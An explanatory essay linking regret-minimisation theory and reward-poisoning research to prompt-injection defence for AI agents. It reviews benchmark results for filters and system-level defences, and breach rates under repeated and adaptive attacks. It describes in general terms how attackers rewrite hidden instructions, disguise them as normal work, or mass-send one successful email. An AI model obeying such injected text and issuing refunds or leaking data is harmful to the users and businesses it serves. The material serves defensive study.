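With full feedback, this is Hedge with a fixed learning rate k. A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines earlier inputs into a weighted sum, can add up the past losses and multiply the totals by −k. A standard final step, softmax, then turns the results into these probabilities.

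Park and Ozdaglar prove that for some k of order 1/√T, up to logarithms, this rule is a stationary point of the regret-based training loss, where the gradient is zero. By symmetry, the proof only needs to consider changes in k. When k is very small, the layer reacts too slowly, and raising k lowers the training loss. Once k is around 1/√T, the layer reacts too much to noise, and raising k further increases the loss, so the slope must be zero somewhere in between. The training data are pure noise in which no action is better on average, yet the resulting rule has Hedge's guarantee against an adversary.

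The theorem covers one simplified layer with full feedback and doesn't prove that training will find this rule. In tests with three actions, 20 rounds and random starting weights, training came close. On average, moving 2.7% of the trained layer's probability between actions would make it match the best-fitting version of smoothed fictitious play. A second design, with a separate attention head for each action, has a stationary point that matches Blum and Mansour's method for achieving low swap regret. Low swap regret limits what a strategic opponent can gain.

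This training is harder to apply to language models because their decisions are sampled text. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a simpler procedure in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*.

1. Describe a decision problem in words, such as a choice between marketing plans, and let the model play it several times.
2. Compute the regret of each run. The trainer can do this because it generated the losses.
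3. Fine-tune the model on the runs with the lowest regret, including the reasoning it wrote, and repeat.

The procedure improved three small open models and GPT-4o mini, and the gains carried over to different horizons, numbers of actions and kinds of reward. But the procedure trains a model to imitate its best runs, whereas the 2024 method concentrates on the worst loss sequences, so the procedure does less to prepare the model for an adversary. Selecting runs with low regret could also teach the model to explore too little, because a run that settles on the best arm by luck has low regret too, although exploration improved in the study.

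### Turning any predictor into a low-regret learner

Developers train language models to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, ask how much a predictor must change so that a learner acting on its predictions has low regret. In their setting, the tokens are successive states of the world, such as price movements or an opponent's moves. The learner receives a probability for each possible next state, chooses an action and then sees which state occurs. It then knows what every action would have earned, so the results don't apply to bandit feedback.

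If the states really follow the distribution that the predictor has learned, always choosing the best action for the prediction gives a pseudo-regret of at most zero. (The paper states this for expected regret, but the proof compares the learner with one fixed action at a time. On a million fair coin flips, even a perfect predictor has an expected regret of about 400, because one side comes up more often by luck.)

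Against an adversary, the learner has to randomise. It plays each action with probability proportional to e^(√T × the action's predicted payoff), which is still close to always playing the action with the highest predicted payoff. Whether this is enough depends on the predictor. For example, if the learner is guessing binary digits and the predictor always gives 1 a probability of 1/3, the learner almost always guesses 0, so an adversary that always plays 1 makes it wrong almost every time.

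The Pólya urn is one predictor that works. It adds one to the count of each state and predicts in proportion to the resulting counts. With two states, if state 1 has come up in six of eight rounds, its predicted probability is 7/10. Acting on these predictions is nearly the same as running Hedge, and regret is at most of order √T · (log T + log K) for K actions.

Mohri and colleagues combine the urn with any existing predictor.

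1. After each round, compute the regret the learner would have if it had always acted on the original predictor, and the regret it would have if it had always acted on the urn.
2. Keep using the original predictor as long as its regret exceeds the urn's by less than a limit. After s rounds, the limit is s ln K / √T + √(8(1 + α) s ln T), where the designer chooses α.
3. If the difference ever reaches the limit, use the urn for the rest of the run.

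For two actions, a million rounds, α = 1 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the limit is about 1,500 after 10,000 rounds and 15,600 at the end. Like the algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues, this one switches based on regret, so drift that the predictor forecasts doesn't trigger the switch.

The learner's regret is low because it exceeds the urn's by at most roughly the limit before the switch, and the learner and the urn make the same choices afterward. Total regret is therefore at most the urn's regret plus about the limit, which is of order √T up to logarithms.

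**The modification hardly changes the predictor.** If the states follow the original predictor's distribution, taking the best action for each prediction maximises expected payoff. Apart from a small loss from randomising, which the first term of the limit covers, the original's regret can then greatly exceed the urn's only through bad luck. The chance of reaching the limit at any point in the run is at most K/T^α, or two in a million in the example. The total variation distance between the original and modified predictors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of sequences, is therefore also at most K/T^α. Setting α = 2 makes this bound a million times smaller and raises the final limit by only about a fifth.

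### When the model sees only a limited window

Real models read only the most recent L tokens. Even the best learner with such a window can have regret of order 1/√L per round, however long it runs. Mohri and colleagues prove that some predictors can't achieve even this rate without a large change to their predictions.

The counterexample uses a de Bruijn sequence, a circle of binary digits that contains every pattern of length L exactly once. For L = 3, one such circle is 00010111. The original predictor predicts the digit that follows the last three in the circle, so after 010 it predicts 1. A mirror process always produces the opposite of the predicted digit, so after 010 it produces 0.

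If both processes start with three random digits, all eight patterns are equally likely in every later round of either one, so the window doesn't show which process is running. A model that stays close to the original predictor must predict the circle's next digit for most patterns, and those predictions are wrong in the mirror process. Random guesses would be right half the time. A fourth digit would distinguish the processes by showing whether the latest digit followed the circle.

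The theorem covers windows half as long as the run. Any model with the same window either differs from the original by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has regret above T/24 on some sequence, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, T/24 is about 41,700.

A longer window solves the problem because the learner can apply the conversion from many starting points in the extra part of the window and average the resulting choices. For binary guesses over a million rounds with α = 1, the bound is about 0.47 per round with 1,000 extra tokens, hardly better than the 0.5 that coin flips guarantee. With 100,000 extra tokens, it is about 0.06.

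The paper also tested the idea on small transformers with a window of 1,024 digits. The original model trained on sequences in which the chance of a 1 was 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. A model can't learn the modified behaviour from ordinary data, because that behaviour almost never occurs there. Training for the robust version therefore added urn sequences on which the original model had high regret, and used only the part of each urn sequence after that regret became high.

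| Compared with the original transformer | Average difference per prediction | Total variation distance over whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, different random seed | 0.016 | 0.42 |
| Robust version | 0.020 | 0.76 |
| Trained only on urn sequences | 0.153 | 1.00 |

The robust version had very low regret on eight test distributions, four of which drifted periodically. On the original training distribution, its regret was about −0.16 per round, the same as the original model's. Regret is negative there because the model changes its guess halfway and is right two thirds of the time, while either fixed guess is right half the time. The distance of 0.76 is much larger than the tiny change in the theorem, although changing only the random seed produces a distance of 0.42. The test digits were random, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform against an adversary.

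### Learning from poisoned rewards

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer directly to cope with an attacker. The network has GPT-2's design but trains on decision problems instead of text. It learns to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. In a new problem, it starts with an empty record and learns from the rounds it plays, without changing its weights.

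A second stage of training adds attackers. In each round, with fixed probability ε, the transformer sees a reward chosen by the attacker instead of the true one. The attacker sees the action and the true reward before choosing, and it is penalized if its changes exceed a budget. Each training problem has its own attacker, which learns to reduce the transformer's true reward while the transformer learns to find the best action from the poisoned record.

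Suppose arm A's losses are always close to 0.3 and arm B's are close to 0.5. With ε = 0.4, an attacker who adds 0.6 to A's loss whenever possible raises its observed average to 0.54. UCB1 would settle on B, and more data wouldn't help. The total corruption grows in proportion to T, so the corruption bounds for Tsallis-INF and similar algorithms also give no useful guarantee. But a learner trained on such attacks can learn to discount the losses near 0.9.

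In bandit experiments with trained attackers, the transformer did significantly better than both standard algorithms and versions of UCB designed to resist corruption. It kept this advantage against attackers that react to earlier rounds and in problems where actions change the state. However, the method has no regret bound, so a kind of attack missing from its training might still succeed. Training also requires clean environments and knowledge of the best action in each. The attacker can change only numerical rewards, so the experiments don't cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads.

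## What do the theorems imply for an AI agent that serves both ordinary users and attackers?

An AI agent that handles customer service for an online shop, for example, answers requests, reads emails and web pages, keeps notes about customers and can issue refunds. Most people who write to it are honest and a few are not, so it seems to face the mixture of random and hostile inputs that the theory describes. Which theorems apply depends on the part of the agent's work being considered and on whether the agent learns from that part.

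### Rounds, actions, losses and corruption

| The agent's work | Round | Action | Loss | What an attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | one request | answer, refuse, ask a question or pass the request to a person | harm or inconvenience from that choice | the request |
| Reading emails and web pages | one step of a task | the next command to other software, such as a search or a refund | damage done, or a task left unfinished | text that the agent reads |
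| Keeping memory | one decision about a note | store, ignore or delete it | errors in later tasks | notes that persist |
| Learning from ratings | one rated answer | one of several answer styles | 1 minus the rating | the rating |

The corruption bounds assume that an adversary alters the losses the learner sees, which fits only the last row. A prompt injection alters what the agent reads, and the loss that follows is real because the refund has left the shop's account. The closest results are those on adversarial contexts and injected inputs. Attacks on memory are harder still to analyze, because a false note can affect every later task that uses it, and ordinary regret does not measure such lasting effects.

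For ratings, the bounds give usable numbers. Suppose the agent chooses between two answer styles, one of which earns ratings 0.1 higher on average, and 1% of a million ratings are fake. Each fake rating changes a loss by at most 1, so the corruption C is at most 10,000. The model still covers fake users who see the answer before rating it, because a plan for rating each style is equivalent to one loss per arm, fixed before the learner draws an arm. Tsallis-INF's pseudo-regret is then at most about 3,120 on the ratings received and about 23,000 on the ratings that honest users would have given. Always choosing the worse style would give a pseudo-regret of 100,000.

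But a rating may be a poor measure of loss. A fraudster who talks the agent into an undeserved refund will give the agent five stars. A learner with low regret on ratings could therefore learn to give in to fraud, even if nobody falsified a rating.

### Fixed models behind fixed filters

A developer may train a model, put a filter in front of it and leave both unchanged until the next release. Regret bounds don't apply directly to such an agent, because they describe how a learner improves by observing losses, and this agent observes none. A test in which 1% of attacks succeed estimates the agent's weakness to those attacks, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it in every later round.

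The developer does learn, by replacing the filter. Suppose each release is a round, and the developer has ten candidate filters and can test them all on the recorded attacks afterwards. Hedge's regret bound over 20 releases is √(20 ln 10), or about 6.8. This bound is valid, but it is about a third of the largest possible loss, which is too weak to be useful. The recorded attacks also targeted the filter in use, and a different filter would have drawn different attacks. Policy regret accounts for this, but no algorithm can keep it low against every adaptive adversary.

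### Defences against fixed and adaptive attackers

Researchers judge a prompt injection defence by the share of attacks that succeed, the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes and, less often, the share of harmless inputs the defence flags. The share of attacks that succeed depends heavily on whether the attacker is allowed to adapt to the defence.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences against a fixed attacker, which always used the same hand-written text, and an adaptive one. The adaptive attacker used a language model to rewrite the hidden instructions over six rounds, guided only by how often each version succeeded, and had no information about which defence was in place. Some of the defences are filters that look for suspicious text, and others are system-level designs that limit what the agent may do. The table shows results for agents running GPT-4o-mini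 on open-ended coding, shopping and everyday tasks.

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| DataFilter | filter | 41.7% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| PIGuard | filter | 25.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | filter | 1.7% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| Progent | system | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
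| DRIFT | system | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | system | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

(An adaptive figure can be lower than the fixed one because the study required each adaptive attack to differ from all its starting texts.)

ProtectAI and Progent stop many attacks, but they also stop almost all the work. The study doesn't count false alarms separately, so they show up only as lost tasks. On an older set of simpler tasks, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Progent lowered ordinary task success on that set by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL, another system-level design, was the most effective defence overall on the older set, but it lowered ordinary task success the most on four of five models.

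ROPE looks best in the table, but it comes from several of the same researchers, so an independent test would be valuable. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time on the simpler tasks, even with no defence.

Reported results can be much better when only fixed attacks are tested. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model to find and delete injected text before the agent read it. With GPT-4.1, the defence flagged 0.56% of harmless inputs and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. None of the four fixed attacks achieved its goal, compared with a combined success rate of 54.5% without the defence. The agent completed 72.0% of its tasks under attack, up from 64.3%. With the older GPT-3.5, the defence flagged 11.2% of harmless inputs. The ProtectAI filter, which the paper tested for comparison,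 flagged 28.4%, which helps explain why it ruined so many tasks in the table. The paper also reports that PromptArmor resists adaptive attacks, but the figures above don't measure that.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a group of existing defences on a small open model. On average, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of that difference may reflect the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

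The paper's own defence, RETA, trains the agent to check whether its next step follows from the user's task, rather than whether a text looks hostile. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against another, and none exceeded 10%. The agents kept most of their success rate on ordinary tasks. The paper measures how much caution hurts ordinary use by counting completed tasks, not by a false-alarm rate.

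*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to learning from feedback. Its method alternates between searching for attacks that still get past the agent and retraining the agent on them. By default, a quarter of the training prompts contain no attack. The bandit learner here is the attacker, which picks a line of attack to refine by adding a bonus for rarely tried options to each option's record of success, much as UCB1 does.

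On three benchmarks, CODEL cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the agent completed 77.9% of ordinary tasks. CODEL trained the agent against adaptive attacks, but the benchmarks' own attacks are fixed. The paper's headline results include no false-alarm rate, and the method has no regret bound. The method also depends on simulated attacks whose outcome the trainer can judge, whereas a deployed agent may never find out that someone has deceived it.

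In the same paper, Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks by hand so that the hidden request looked like part of the normal work, without changing the attacker's goals. The attacks' success rate against one defence, TSGuard, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%.

### One million requests

Attacks are rare in most streams of requests, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag more honest requests than attacks. For example, if an agent receives a million requests and 0.1% are hostile, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests will flag 950 attacks and 9,990 honest requests.

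| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the flagged requests are attacks. If a person spends one minute on each flag, checking them all takes 182 hours, including 166 hours on honest requests. The burden is worse if the filter checks every page the agent reads. If each honest task involves 30 harmless pages, a 1% false-alarm rate per page interrupts 26% of those tasks, assuming that the errors are independent.

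Real guards can have higher false-alarm rates than this. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models as guards for web-browsing agents on a fixed set of pages, half of them hostile. Its recall and precision figures imply the false-alarm rates below. The last two columns apply each guard to the million requests.

| Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Attacks caught in a million | False alarms in a million |
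|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.7% | 0.7% | 917 | 6,600 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.8% | 965 | 38,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 974 | 165,000 |

The last guard catches 57 more attacks than the first and raises about 158,000 more false alarms. Many of the harmless test pages contained inserted notices and messages, so false-alarm rates on ordinary pages may be lower. Cao and colleagues trained a guard, WARD, against attackers that adapted to it, and report nearly perfect detection with few false alarms. They measured the guard's detection and false alarms separately from how well an agent completes its tasks.

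A fixed filter's errors grow in proportion to traffic, so ten million requests would bring 99,900 false alarms. The abstention theorems guarantee much slower growth. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can have as few as two expected abstentions on them over the whole run. But the theorems assume that some rule from a class of limited complexity labels every input correctly, which may not hold for hostile text. An identically worded request to pay an invoice is harmless if it comes from the user's landlord and an attack if it comes from a stranger. A rule can label such requests correctly only if its input includes the text's source.

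### When attackers may retry

Now suppose each of the 1,000 attackers keeps trying until one attempt gets through or they reach a limit. Each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, and honest traffic stays the same.

| Attempts allowed | Attackers who get through | Hostile requests flagged | Share of all flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 9% |
| 10 | 401 | 7,624 | 43% |
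| 100 | 994 | 18,888 | 65% |

With 100 attempts each, almost every attacker succeeds, although the filter still catches 95% of attempts and its alarms have become more reliable. If the shop counts flags per person and blocks an account after three, 143 attackers get through instead of 994. If the honest requests come from 99,900 customers with ten requests each, the shop wrongly blocks only about 11 of them. That figure assumes false alarms are random, but a customer whose work involves text that looks like instructions could trigger the filter every time. For prompt injection, the shop would have to block the page or the sender, because the customer whose agent reads the text is usually innocent.

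Treating repeated attacks as independent is only a rough approximation. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some situations evidently resist many attempts, so a low success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to how many situations a persistent attacker can eventually breach.

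Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email that works, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it. The 50 missed attacks in the example could all be copies of one message.

### What the laboratories report

The September 2026 system card gives results by attempt and by scenario. Each pair in the table shows the figure without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, then the figure with them.

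| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 38, then 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 2, then 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%, then 0% | 10, then 0 of 110 |

In coding, the safeguards stop more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but an attacker who keeps trying still succeeds in almost every scenario. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. For browsing, Anthropic used a fixed set of attacks developed against an older model, so the 0% result doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who adapted to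 them.

Progress has been fast in some areas. VentureBeat reported that in a similar computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards. Fable 5.1 was breached in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

On Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, Fable 5.1's failure rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The best result for another developer's model in the comparison was 9.2% for 15 attempts. Such figures age quickly. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, when the reported test covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the figure was 4.8%. (The later test also sent some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.)

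OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the test may not show how well the model resists unfamiliar methods. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Neither company reports false-alarm rates or success on ordinary tasks alongside these results, so readers can't tell how much the protection hinders ordinary users.

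### Which lessons carry over

An agent may resist attackers better if it randomises its choices. This benefit is proved for bandit problems, where an adversary can make any deterministic learner fail, but it extends to prompt injection only by analogy. Suppose two filters have different blind spots and the agent picks one of them with equal probability for each request. An attack that passes only the first filter then needs two attempts on average. Running both filters would stop it every time, so randomising makes sense only if running both is impractical.

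**An agent can limit each source's influence on its learning.** For ratings, the benefit is proved in a model, because the corruption bounds shrink as C does. Ten fake accounts that submit 1,000 ratings each can cause a corruption of 10,000, but only 200 if the shop counts at most 20 ratings per account. The limit does little if new accounts are free. A similar limit on memory, such as letting no single web page add more than a few notes, is supported only by analogy. Cao and colleagues include memory manipulation among their six types of attack, but the bounds for ratings don't cover one false note that affects many later tasks.

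**Continuing to sample rejected options** lets a good arm recover from corruption, which is also proved in a model. An agent can safely retry an unpopular answer style, but it shouldn't make dangerous payments to see whether they have become safe. For a filter, the equivalent is having people check a random sample of its decisions. Checking 5% of the flags in the example would cover about 500 honest requests, enough for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Missed attacks are much harder to measure this way because they make up one in 19,800 of the requests let through. A random sample of 10,000 of those requests would contain at least one missed attack only about 40% of the time.

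**An agent should decline or escalate when unsure.** The tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions is proved in a model with no penalty for abstaining on injected inputs, but a shop's staff would have to read those inputs. The experiments also suggest caution about where to send doubtful requests. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model often answers instead. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The classifier didn't pick requests at random, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models, but it shows that a fallback can become the weakest point. Asking the user may also be risky. Sehwag and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, found that agents become much easier to hijack while seeking clarification.

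**Restricting irreversible actions by design** has the most direct experimental support. In Ma and colleagues' simpler tasks, attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time in every task category, for each of the three main models. The theory also supports this restriction, because low regret can't undo permanent harm.

### The case for relying on system design

Some security specialists would give the last lesson priority over learning. An attacker can reword a text endlessly, but no wording can make an agent issue a refund that the software doesn't allow. Such a limit doesn't require recognising hostile text or assuming anything about the mixture of inputs, and it doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. According to Ma and colleagues, ROPE and CaMeL have this property against reworded attacks as long as their rules are correct, because they track where each piece of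 information came from.

OpenAI has moved in this direction. The Decoder reports that the company has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In its March 2026 guidance, OpenAI aims to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds instead of identifying every malicious input, according to the security vendor Penligent. Blockchain News describes one such measure in ChatGPT. If the system detects that an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

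One drawback of limiting an agent's actions is that the user must state clearly what they want, and people often delegate because they don't want to spell it out. When a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the list's contents determine what the agent does. On such tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had named the action and all its details. Progent and DRIFT avoided most of these failures, but on many of the tasks they did so by allowing the agent only to read, which also prevents it from doing what the user asked. Limits also can't stop harm done through permitted actions, such as a fraudulent refund of an allowed size.

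The evidence favours relying on design rather than learning for actions that could do serious or permanent harm. Learning is better suited to choices whose losses are small and visible, and design can keep them small, for example by capping refunds. Suppose the shop's agent learns which of two refund policies loses less money, and staff eventually discover every wrongful refund. Over a million requests, Tsallis-INF's worst-case bound is about 3,120 times the largest possible loss per request. That is about $6.2 million if the agent can refund up to $2,000, but about $62,000 if refunds are capped at $20.
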